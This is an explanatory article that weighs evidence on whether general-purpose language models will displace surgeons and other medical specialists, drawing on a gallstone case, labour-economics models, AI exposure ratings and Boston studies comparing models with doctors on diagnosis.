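# Will general-purpose language models displace surgeons and other medical specialists? The evidence so far

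## What specialists do, and what would count as evidence of displacement

A medical specialist is a doctor trained and certified in a single field, such as surgery, cardiology or radiology. A generalist, such as a family doctor, treats a broad range of conditions and refers patients to a specialist for problems beyond that range. General-purpose language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text, and often images, and will attempt almost any task described in words. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people have argued over whether such models could take over specialists' work. Surgery is the hardest test because surgeons work with their hands, but operating is only part of their job. Even a routine operation, such as removing a gallbladder, involves a good deal of other work.

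### A patient with gallstones

Gallstones form in the gallbladder, a small sac under the liver that stores bile. About 10 to 15 per cent of adults have them, and about 80 per cent of those people have no symptoms, according to *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy versus conservative management for adults with uncomplicated symptomatic gallstones* (2024), the report of a British trial called C-GALL. Suppose a woman of fifty has had several attacks of pain under her right ribs, a symptom of gallstones. Her family doctor orders liver blood tests and an ultrasound scan, as recommended by NICE, the body that writes England's treatment guidelines. The scan shows stones, and the doctor refers her to a surgeon.

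The surgeon asks the patient when the pain comes, what else might explain it and what other illnesses she has, then examines her abdomen. The surgeon next reviews her scans and blood results. The American College of Surgeons expects surgeons to review everything pertinent to the case personally (*Statement of Principles Underlying Surgeon Responsibility Toward the Patient*, 2026). If her bile duct looks wide but the ultrasound shows no stone in it, NICE suggests considering a magnetic resonance scan of the ducts.

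A surgeon could defend either operating on this woman or managing her gallstones conservatively, and her own wishes may settle the choice. C-GALL randomly assigned 434 patients with painful but uncomplicated gallstones to surgery or to conservative management, meaning pain relief, advice on diet and an operation only if it became necessary. Over 18 months the two groups reported the same bodily pain. The surgery group had fewer lingering gallstone problems at two years, but its care cost about £1,000 more per patient. If her gallbladder were acutely inflamed, NICE would recommend surgery within a week of diagnosis.

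*Domain 2* of the Royal College of Surgeons of England's professional standards requires that, before agreeing to an operation, patients be told about the likely benefit, the option of no treatment and every risk, however small. It also forbids taking consent in the anaesthetic room. The surgeon may delegate part of the conversation to a colleague. *Decision making and consent*, the guidance from Britain's medical regulator, the General Medical Council, requires that colleague to have the right training and holds the treating doctor responsible for making sure that the patient has understood and agreed.

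The operation itself normally takes 45 to 60 minutes and requires about four small cuts, as the London hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas' explains in *Gallbladder removal surgery (cholecystectomy)*. In about 5 in 100 cases, the surgeon finds unexpected inflammation and scarring and may have to switch to one large cut. University Hospitals Bristol puts the risk of a bile leak at about 1 in 100 and of injury to the main bile duct at about 1 in 300.

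Most patients go home the same day, and Guy's and St Thomas' does not usually see them in clinic again, but the surgeon's duties continue. According to the American College of Surgeons, these last until the risk of complications is small, and they include telling the patient what the operation found. English standards also require a prompt explanation and apology if the patient comes to harm. Several surgeons may share these duties, but someone must be responsible for each one. The American Hospital Association (2016) reported a College statement that the lead surgeon is "personally responsible for the patient's welfare throughout the operation".

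| Step | Words | Sight or touch | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Questions, answers, old records | How ill she looks | Access to her records |
| Examination | The written findings | Hands on the abdomen | Her permission |
| Scans and blood tests | Results and written reports | The images | Ordering the tests |
| Decision to operate | Guidelines, risks, her wishes | Signs of frailty | The surgeon recommends, she chooses |
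| Consent | Explanation and record | Whether she seems to follow | A qualified person obtains it |
| Operation | The report afterwards | Nearly everything | A surgeon in charge |
| Complications and follow-up | Calls, letters, test results | Wound, abdomen, repeat surgery | Prescribing, discharge |
| Answering for the result | Explanation, apology | None | A person whom others can hold to account |

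Every row involves words, so a system built on text is relevant to surgery. But many of those words could be written only after someone had looked at the patient or pressed on the body. The College in England advises against remote consultations for high-risk conditions that may need a physical examination, and a text-only chatbot has even less information than a surgeon on a video call.

### Language models, image classifiers, retrieval tools and robots

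Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model until it is good at predicting the next fragment of a document from the text before it. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Nobody writes rules for gallstones into it. The same model can draft the surgeon's letter, list other explanations for the pain or translate a leaflet into Polish. *Between the scalpel and algorithms* (Lima, Gonçalves and Lima, 2025) contrasts this range with earlier medical language software, which handled narrow tasks that its makers had fixed in advance. A multimodal model also takes images, video or sound as input, so it can handle parts of the table's third column, though not touch.

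An image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled, and it returns a label or a score. Even one that found gallstones on ultrasound with perfect accuracy would not help decide whether to remove them. A clinical retrieval tool searches a collection of medical literature and uses a language model to write an answer from the results. Its performance depends on the search and the collection as well as the model, so findings about it do not apply directly to a chatbot.

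Surgical robots are even further removed from language models. The usual kind has mechanical arms that a surgeon moves from a console, and it is commonly used to remove gallbladders. The US Food and Drug Administration says in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that such a device is not really a robot, since it cannot operate without direct human control. This arrangement, in which a human moves the machine at every moment, is called teleoperation. Researchers have also built robots that do parts of an operation on tissue by themselves, but that skill is separate from anything a chatbot does.

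The rules for reporting studies also differ by technology. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* lists one standard for AI that reads images and another for models that predict risk. A headline that "AI" has matched doctors may refer to any of these technologies, so it helps to check which one was tested.

### Tasks and jobs

Substitution means that a machine does a task in place of the specialist, as when a model, rather than the surgeon, writes the letter to the family doctor. Augmentation means that the specialist still does the task, but does it better or faster with a machine. For example, a model might search old records for a heart condition before the surgeon decides whether to operate. Displacement means that specialists become fewer, earn less or do a narrower range of work because a machine does what they used to do.

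Substitution can happen without displacement. In C-GALL, the patients in the surgery group who had their operation waited a median of 4.7 months. If models saved surgeons a day of paperwork a week, a hospital with such a queue might operate on more people, or it might hire fewer surgeons. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that a list of the tasks a machine can do is not enough to predict which will happen. The outcome also depends on demand, on new tasks and on how the remaining tasks fit together.

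*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) addresses that last point. It models a job as a bundle of tasks that can be separated at some cost. When the cost of removing a task is low, the machine takes it over and the job narrows; when the cost is high, the machine helps and the human keeps the whole job. Luis Garicano's essay *The task is not the job*, in the newsletter Silicon Continent, gives reasons why a bundle might hold together, and they fit the gallstone case fairly well. Nobody knows beforehand which 5 patients in 100 will have a badly scarred gallbladder, so it is hard to send only the easy cases to a machine. A surgeon who has examined the patient may also read her scan better. And somebody has to be accountable if a model drafts the plan, a human signs it and the result is bad. These arguments are theoretical, and nobody has measured how strong a surgeon's bundle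 is. They do suggest looking in a study for evidence that the task can be separated from the rest of the surgeon's job, as well as evidence that a model can do it.

Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) studied American occupations between 1980 and 2018. Automation took the simpler tasks from bookkeeping and accounting clerks, leaving work that fewer people could do. The number of these clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real hourly pay rose from about $13 to $18. Stock and inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, and their numbers nearly tripled as their pay fell. By that logic, a model that took over surgeons' paperwork would have a very different effect from one that took over their judgement. The parallel is loose because licensing stops less expert workers from simply becoming surgeons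 when the work gets easier.

Gans shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task. In a hospital, a surgeon might keep their job while a trainee or assistant loses theirs.

### From exam questions to employment figures

Much of the evidence on language models in medicine comes from the least demanding kind of test. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* reports that assessments of their clinical ability rely mainly on standardised medical exams. An exam question might describe a wide bile duct and a clear ultrasound and ask for the next scan. A correct answer shows that the model can produce the relevant knowledge, but the question supplies all the facts that matter, and it or a very similar one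 may have been in the model's training data. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* covers 39 sets of clinical test questions and tasks, 10 of which were documented in too little detail for a proper assessment.

A vignette, or written patient case, requires more of the model, which may have to give a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of conditions that could explain the problem) or a management plan (the tests, treatments and follow-up for this patient). But whoever wrote the case has already taken the history and left out most of the irrelevant details. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) partly addresses this by using 304 published cases that begin with only two or three sentences. The doctor or model must request each further fact or test from a separate program. This tests the choice of questions, but only on cases that a journal picked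 for their difficulty and teaching value.

Real patient records are messier than prepared test cases. Researchers can give a model the notes of past patients and compare its advice with what the doctors did, ideally using blinded raters, who do not know whether a person or a model wrote each answer. The notes contain only what a doctor thought to ask, feel for and write down, so the model still relies on some of that doctor's skill. They also cannot show how a patient would have fared if the model's advice had been followed instead. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, a comparison on 493 past hospital admissions, says its findings should not be taken as evidence of clinical superiority or patient safety.

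Supervised work with live patients shows whether a model works well when people are vague, frightened or in a hurry. Because the supervisor is there to stop dangerous mistakes, it doesn't show what would happen without one. Small studies also miss rare harms. Bile duct injury, for example, occurs in 1 in 300 operations. In a study of 100 operations, there is about a 72 per cent chance that no injury will occur. If a new system tripled the risk, there would still be about a 37 per cent chance of no injury.

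Randomised trials with health outcomes are the best way to find out whether a change in care helps or harms patients. Chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups should be alike in other respects, and researchers then compare their pain, complications or deaths. A trial that compares doctors using a model with doctors working without one tests augmentation. To test substitution, a trial needs an arm in which the model does the task alone. Some trials randomise doctors and then score their answers to vignettes, which doesn't directly measure anyone's health. Trials are also slow. C-GALL randomised its first patient in August 2016 and published its full report in June 2024, and a language model that old would be long obsolete. Trials of language models in patient care are scarce too. Of the 187 studies that *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* reviewed, only 4 put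 a language model into real clinical work, none of them in a randomised trial.

Measuring displacement requires employment data on how many specialists have posts, what they earn and what they do all day. Even a good clinical trial doesn't measure this. It is hard to establish what caused a change in employment, because the number of surgeons also depends on training places, retirements and hospital budgets. Surgeons also take many years to train, so an effect could appear late. Gans adds that hospitals may redesign a job around the machine, in which case headcount and payroll can look steady while the work changes a great deal.

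### Which doctors the model is up against

Every comparison with "doctors" depends on which doctors took part. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* tested 17 primary care doctors and 4 hospital generalists. They could not use search engines or any other outside help, a reasonable restriction because the answers were online. But a generalist would normally pass such cases to a specialist, and the paper itself raises the question of whether the fair comparison is with one doctor or a whole hospital team. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) has a similar limit. Nine primary care doctors worked through 200 scenarios, with one doctor per scenario, and 53 of the scenarios went beyond a generalist's scope.

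Specialists may also take part in a study as judges, without having their own work compared with the AI's. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), nearly 150 specialists from 30 fields judged pairs of answers from AI systems. This is a sound way to rank the systems, but it doesn't show whether the specialists would have written better answers themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI on chemical and biological tasks, requires studies that use an "expert" baseline to state how many people took part, their field and their qualifications. Medical studies could use the same rule.

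A model that outperforms trainees might change who covers the night shift. If a model outperforms generalists, family doctors who use it might refer fewer patients to surgeons, who could then have less work even if no model has matched them. To learn whether a model could replace specialists, researchers have to test it against specialists working in their own field with their usual tools. For the woman with gallstones, that means surgeons who regularly remove gallbladders and who can view her scans and examine her in person.

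## Which parts of a specialist's work are most exposed

### The case for displacement

Specialists spend much of their time reading records, reasoning about them and writing up conclusions, and language models already do all three well. In *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, a New York Times article, Kolata (2026) asked doctors what that leaves for them. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist, said AI's reasoning and diagnosis were "already outpacing what physicians can do". He advises the company behind OpenEvidence, an AI program for doctors, and co-founded two AI start-ups. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford internist (a doctor who treats adults without surgery), has not worked with AI companies. He said he and many colleagues now have to ask when to "get out of the way and let a computer take over".

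Models are also cheap and always available, while patients can wait months to see a specialist. OpenAI gives verified American doctors a free clinical version of ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 outscored doctors on OpenAI's own set of written clinical tasks, even though the doctors had unlimited time and web access. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026).

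Models keep improving. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. The estimate comes from software work, so it is only a rough guide to medicine.

Lee Schwamm, a neurologist at Yale, described a less direct way AI could displace specialists. In an electrocardiogram, a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity, AI can find patterns that cardiologists can't see. This lets it detect conditions that ordinarily require an echocardiogram, an expensive ultrasound scan of the heart. A general practitioner with such a program can then do a job that used to need a cardiologist. Programs that read electrocardiograms are usually classifiers built for that purpose, so their success isn't evidence about chatbots,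 but the same reasoning applies to any tool that lets a generalist treat a patient without referring them to a specialist.

John Pandolfino, a reflux specialist at Northwestern University, uses a program he calls GERDBot to question patients at his clinic. Those with worrying symptoms see a doctor right away, and the rest get a call within a week from a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Pandolfino now sees fewer patients, mostly people who need his expertise. He has also built a program to guide less specialised gastroenterologists through diagnosis and treatment, and he expects AI to "make people like me less and less valuable". But his waiting list used to be as long as six months, so for now GERDBot may be shortening waits more than reducing the need for specialists.

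### The case against

Schwamm is much more doubtful about chatbots. He gives the example of a patient who woke up dizzy, with a "dead" arm and trouble speaking. "Dizzy" might mean faint, or that the room was spinning. A "dead" arm might be numb or weak, and patients confuse the two. Schwamm can prick the arm with a pin to find out. A chatbot works only with the information it gets and, he said, "has no way to extract that information itself". That overstates the case a little, since a chatbot can ask what the patient means by "dizzy", though it can't do the pin test.

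Patrick Hudson, a retired plastic and hand surgeon, argues in *Future of AI in medicine* (2026) that AI replaces tasks but not "fiduciary responsibility", meaning the duty to act in the patient's interest and answer for the result. He writes that a robot can follow a plan, but the surgeon must know when to abandon one. A surgeon may have to make that decision after discovering a badly scarred gallbladder halfway through an operation.

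Hudson nevertheless expects standardised outpatient care, telemedicine that follows protocols and repetitive administrative work to shrink, with fewer doctors supervising more patients and pay falling in some areas. He calls this "economic restructuring" rather than extinction, but fewer doctors and lower pay are displacement even if the profession survives.

Other doctors in Kolata's article stress their relationships with patients. Joshua Steinberg, a family doctor in New York State, said that even if an AI had read all the medical literature, "I will still be the expert on my patients". This argument applies better to family doctors than to surgeons, who may meet a patient only two or three times.

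The bundling argument is that a job's tasks are hard to separate. A stricter version, the O-ring model, is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If one bad step in a job ruins the whole result, automating some of the steps makes the remaining ones more valuable. Gans and another economist, Avi Goldfarb, have applied this model to AI. They argue that employment might fall only once AI has automated every task in a job, which for surgeons includes operating.

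Pandolfino and Hudson are on opposite sides of the debate, but both expect machines to take over routine work. They disagree about whether the remaining work will support as many specialists, which depends partly on how much of it there is.

### How researchers rate exposure

Exposure ratings are meant to measure which parts of a specialist's work are most exposed. The best-known method, which has four steps, comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

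1. Split each occupation into tasks. The researchers used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which then listed 19,265 tasks.
2. Give each task a label. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. It is indirectly exposed if that would need extra software built around the model. Otherwise it is not exposed.
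3. Turn the labels into numbers. In the main version of the score, direct exposure counts as 1, indirect exposure as 0.5 and no exposure as 0.
4. Average the numbers across the occupation, with tasks that O\*NET calls "core" counting double.

People and GPT-4 both labelled the activities. The researchers labelled those that clearly required physical work or dexterity, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled most of the others. These raters were not chosen for their knowledge of medicine, and Eloundou and colleagues list their unfamiliarity with many occupations as a basic limitation. On the main score, people and GPT-4 agreed about 66 per cent of the time.

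The raters had in mind the text-only models behind ChatGPT in early 2023. They counted reading an image as needing extra software, so even a radiologist's central task could receive only half credit for exposure.

### The ratings for doctors

General paediatricians scored 48 per cent on the 2023 measure. Occupations that require an internship or residency, a group that includes doctors, averaged 36 per cent when rated by humans and 38 per cent when rated by GPT-4. The GPT-4 average drops to 6 per cent if only direct exposure counts and rises to 71 per cent if indirect exposure gets full credit.

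Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rebuilt the measure for current systems that can browse the web and use office software. Seven models rated 18,796 pairings of occupation and task. Each model had to break a task into smaller steps and label it by the step that took up most of the time, so that a quick letter at the end of a long examination would not make the whole task look exposed. Their main finding is that most of the disagreement with the 2023 ratings concerns how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet, a question no data can settle. They also say the 48 per cent figure for paediatricians may be too high.

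Another approach is to look at what people use chatbots for. In its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, matches samples of conversations to O\*NET tasks. In the first edition, from 2025, Anthropic found relatively low use for the tasks of very highly paid occupations such as physicians. This could mean that Claude doesn't help doctors much, or that they use other products.

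For each occupation, the January 2026 edition multiplied Claude's success rate on each task by the share of working time it takes up. Radiologists rose sharply on this measure because Claude had high success rates on the two tasks that fill most of their day, interpreting images and writing reports. But Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and nobody checked its readings against a radiologist's. The method also classifies conversations rather than users, so some of the radiology conversations may have come from patients asking about their own scans. The measure can't show whether radiologists have lost jobs or pay.

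In March 2026 Anthropic combined the 2023 ratings with data on how people use Claude at work, giving full weight to tasks they hand over entirely and half weight to tasks they work on with Claude. The 2023 raters marked authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic found no sign in its data of anyone using Claude for that. Legal limits, missing software links and the need for human checks can all keep a suitable task out of the usage data. Mouchel and colleagues point out that the measure also gives a score of zero to any task the 2023 raters marked as unexposed, however often people now use Claude for it.

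The choice of method matters most when measuring high exposure. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares the usual exposure ratings with a measure based on simulated work. The two agree closely on which skills go with at least moderate exposure. For high exposure, the importance of basic skills such as writing and programming explains about 53 per cent of the variation in the usual ratings, but only about 9 per cent in the simulated ones. A claim that a specialty is "highly exposed" may therefore depend heavily on the method used.

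### The surgeon's task list

The table below covers eleven tasks from O\*NET's entries for surgeons. The labels in the last column are illustrative, not published ratings. Each label is based on the most time-consuming part of the task.

| Task | Where a model could help | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Operate on patients | Hardly at all | None |
| Follow established techniques during the operation | Revising the steps beforehand | None |
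| Examine the patient to judge condition and surgical risk | Working out a risk score from the findings | None |
| Review history, allergies and results to confirm the need for surgery and choose a procedure | Summarising records, setting out the options | Indirect |
| Prescribe treatment before and after surgery | Drafting orders for a signature | Indirect |
| Diagnose disorders and treat them with medicine or surgery | Suggesting diagnoses | None |
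| Direct nurses, assistants and trainees | Drafting handover notes | None |
| Advise other doctors and assist at their operations | Drafting the advice | None |
| Refer patients to other specialists | Writing the letter | Direct |
| Check instruments and the operating room for sterility | Hardly at all | None |
| Develop and test new surgical techniques | Searching papers, analysing results | Indirect |

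If each task has equal weight and indirect exposure counts as half, one directly exposed task and three indirectly exposed ones give a score of 2.5 out of 11, or 23 per cent. Two of the other tasks combine thinking with operating: diagnosing and treating, and advising and assisting. If a rater judged those two by the thinking involved and called them indirectly exposed, the score would rise to 32 per cent, even though surgeons' work had not changed.

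The list itself is also a poor map of the job. Operating and following surgical technique are separate lines, though they happen during the same hours. With equal weights, a referral letter counts for as much as an operation. None of the eleven lines mentions obtaining consent, dealing with complications or explaining a bad result. (O\*NET's separate entry for paediatric surgeons does include informing parents.)

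Tasks that are not exposed to language models may still be exposed to robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings, and that they are competitive with human labour on cost for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. Nursing was not highly exposed, because current robots can do little of it even under tightly controlled conditions. Elon Musk's forecast that robots will overtake surgeons therefore concerns a different technology from the language models that these ratings assess.

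### What the saved time could do

Suppose a surgeon works 50 hours a week and spends 20 of them operating. If models halve the time needed for everything else, the same work takes 35 hours, which frees 30 per cent of the week. Filling that time with more patients of the same kind would let the surgeon treat about 43 per cent more people, without models doing any of the operating or replacing any surgeon.

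But to treat 43 per cent more patients, the surgeon would have to operate for almost 29 hours a week instead of 20. That would take more operating rooms, anaesthetists, nurses and beds, and a hospital without them would gain much less. If the number of patients stayed the same, seven surgeons could do the work of ten.

Assuming that models could halve all the other work is also generous, because many tasks in the table involve using the hands or talking to people. If models could halve the time spent on only half of that work, they would save 15 per cent of the week and raise capacity by a factor of about 1.18. Checking and correcting the model's work also takes time. When Anthropic allowed for Claude's failures, its estimate of the gain in American productivity fell from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year. At the other extreme, if models did everything except operate, one surgeon could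 handle 2.5 times as many patients. Any further increase would require faster operations or someone else to do them.

### What the ratings leave out

Exposure ratings measure time saved, but in medicine the harm a mistake can do often matters more. Eloundou and colleagues count quality as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. That test is reasonable for a press release but less so for surgery, because a patient whose surgeon relied on a faulty summary may notice nothing wrong until weeks after the operation.

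The ratings also assume that a job is the sum of its listed tasks. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may omit some necessary skills and that some tasks depend on earlier ones. They write that if the breakdown is wrong, their analysis would "largely be invalidated".

In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users (Anthropic, June 2026), people estimated what share of their tasks AI could do. The estimates from those with at least 15 years' experience were about 10 percentage points lower than those from people in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and knowledge of the situation. They may be right, or they may overrate their own work. Few of them were doctors, since the sample leaned heavily towards computing and management.

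High exposure has not so far been a reliable sign of job losses. Anthropic's March study found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, and only tentative signs of slower hiring among workers aged 22 to 25. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and that the change tracked interest rates. Both studies cover the whole American economy, and most occupations have much looser licensing rules and much shorter training than medicine.

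### Forecasts of professional-level AI

Forecasts differ widely even for non-manual work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, while only 5 per cent of American workers expected the same of their own jobs. Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but much of their work is software development, which models are good at.

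The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, used a more demanding milestone. AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts gave a median date of 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a median date of 2047.

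This test covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, so AI could pass it without being able to perform surgery. Radiology is probably included, but AI could outperform radiologists many years before passing the test, because passing requires success in every such occupation.

The dates may also be too late. The panel predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete three- to four-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes in early May, before the survey closed.

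## Diagnosis: emergency records and live patients at a Boston hospital

Exposure ratings estimate what a model could do. For diagnosis, researchers have also tested models and doctors on the same patients. Two of the most detailed comparisons come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. In the first, a language model read the records of emergency patients, and in the second, a different model questioned patients at one of the hospital's clinics before their appointments.

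### Five tests on written cases

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Science, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues reported six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models, which are general-purpose language models that work through a problem at length before answering. Five of the experiments tested an early release, o1-preview, on written cases and took the doctors' scores from earlier studies.

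The first experiment used 143 diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine. o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78 per cent of cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 52 per cent. Two physicians judged its choice of the next test exactly right in 87.5 per cent of 136 cases. Because the journal publishes these puzzles, o1-preview might have seen some of them in training. It did slightly worse on cases published after its training data ended (73.5 per cent against 79.8 per cent), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

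The second experiment used 20 teaching cases and a ten-point scale for how well an answer sets out its reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 answers. Attending physicians, who are fully trained, got full marks on 28 of 80, and residents, who are still training in a specialty, on 16 of 72. The experiment also used these cases to test whether the answers included diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The model's median score was 92 per cent, not significantly higher than the scores of attending physicians, residents or the older GPT-4. With 18 answers or fewer in each group, a real difference in either direction could have gone undetected.

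The gap was largest in the third experiment, on what to do next for the patients in five cases. The median score was 89 per cent for o1-preview and 34 per cent for physicians using their normal reference sources. In the fourth, on six diagnostic cases never publicly released, o1-preview scored 97 per cent and physicians 74 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The fifth compared the model with 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at estimating the probability of a disease before and after a test result. The model did about as well as GPT-4, while the clinicians' estimates varied much more widely.

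A physician who blogs as allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the 89-to-34 gap mostly reflects the marking scheme. One question, on investigating unexplained weight loss, offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. An abdominal scan earned the same single point as asking whether the patient could afford food. Such a scheme favors a model that lists everything over a busy doctor who writes down only the three tests they would order. In one of the journal puzzles, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, and the markers still rated the plan "helpful". Ordering all those tests would delay treatment and expose the patient to needless procedures.

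This is a serious objection to the third experiment, but it doesn't fully explain the results. The model's first suggestion was correct in about half of some very hard cases, and making the list of suggestions longer can't raise that figure.

### The 76 emergency patients

The sixth experiment is better evidence because it used real records and tested the doctors and the model on the same patients. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 76 patients from the hospital's emergency department and took the text of their records at three stages: triage, when staff first sort patients by urgency; the emergency doctor's assessment; and admission to a ward or intensive care. For every stage, the full o1 model and two attending physicians each wrote up to five possible diagnoses.

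Two other attending physicians scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. A 5 meant the list contained the actual diagnosis, and a 4 meant it contained something very close. The blinding worked well, since one scorer answered "can't tell" 84 per cent of the time, and the other 94 per cent, when asked to guess whether a human or an AI had written a list. They gave the same score to only 54 per cent of the lists, so the scoring involved a fair amount of judgement.

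The table shows how many of the 76 patients had an exact or very close diagnosis on each list.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

At triage, o1 was right about 9 more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. By admission, its lead over the better physician was only 2 patients. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at the third. The model missed the diagnosis in 25 patients at triage and 14 at admission, and Brodeur and colleagues did not analyse who these patients were.

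The limit of five diagnoses applied to the doctors as well as to o1, which largely answers the complaint about long lists. The blog post describes 67.1 per cent as the rate at which o1 put the correct diagnosis first, but it is the rate at which that diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list. The blogger's other point is better supported. The model's advantage was greatest when the record contained only the patient's main complaint, vital signs and a nurse's note, and it shrank as doctors added examinations and test results. Surgeons usually see emergency patients after some of that work is done, so their position is closer to the later stages, when o1's advantage was smaller.

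The two physicians were internists, not emergency physicians. Internists diagnose a wide range of illnesses in adults, so the comparison was reasonable, but they do not usually triage patients arriving at an emergency department. They also worked from the written records alone, without seeing the patients. The experiment therefore shows that o1 made better diagnoses from these records than two internists did. It did not test emergency physicians, surgeons, or the doctors who had treated these 76 patients.

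### A second opinion on paper

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they gave both the humans and the models only text, although doctors also use what they see and hear. They add that existing research suggests models are weaker with images and sound.

The researchers also describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept for a second opinion. Emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next, and they may not need the exact diagnosis to do so. Someone with severe abdominal pain and falling blood pressure needs urgent treatment whether or not the first list of diagnoses is correct. Nobody acted on o1's lists, so their effect on treatment is unknown.

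Several experts made similar points in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at the University of Edinburgh, thought such systems were beginning to look like useful second-opinion tools, especially for widening the range of diagnoses a clinician considers. But he wanted studies showing that they reduce harm and avoid unnecessary tests. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that a good average would hide the errors if they were concentrated among older patients, people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms, as they might be.

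The study mostly does not cover surgery. Brodeur and colleagues write that their cases, drawn from internal and emergency medicine, do not represent specialties that require other skills, "such as decisions related to surgery". Some of the 76 patients may have needed an operation, but the experiment tested only diagnosis.

### Why another study found weak differentials

Two weeks before the Science paper, a group at Mass General Brigham, another Boston hospital system, published seemingly opposite results. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received the facts of each case in stages and were asked in turn for a differential diagnosis, tests, a final diagnosis and a management plan. They usually got the final diagnosis right,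 but their failure rates on the differential often exceeded 80 per cent. The hospital system's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, makes the slightly stronger claim that all the models failed more than 80 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's o1 was among the 21 models, so better technology alone doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. Much of the difference comes from how answers were scored. In the Boston emergency experiment, a list of diagnoses passed if it contained the right one or something very close. Rao and colleagues used questions with several correct options, and an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones.

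The second rule is much stricter. A model that judges each option correctly 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would fail about 80 per cent of ten-option questions, because it would get all ten options right only about 20 per cent of the time. The real questions vary and the judgements are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows how a model can fail most questions while getting most of the content right. The models' average accuracy across all types of question was between 81 and 90 per cent.

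Rao and colleagues also used each model's default settings and left optional reasoning switched off. Some models reason even at these settings, and the group designed for reasoning did better overall, though its differential diagnoses were still weak. Medical students marked the answers, one student per answer. Doctors might also fail many of these questions under the same rule, but none were tested, and the researchers state that they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians.

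Even so, the study found that under the same marking rule, the models did much worse on the differential than on the final diagnosis, and this weakness persisted from older models to newer ones. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. This is almost the opposite of the complaint that o1 lists too many possibilities. The failure rate can't be used to tell which is right, because missing diagnoses and extra ones both count as failures.

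If a model considers only gallbladder problems in the woman with gallstones, it may miss a heart problem that causes similar pain. Someone has to decide which causes to test for if the model lists every possible one.

### Newer models and 150 simulated patients

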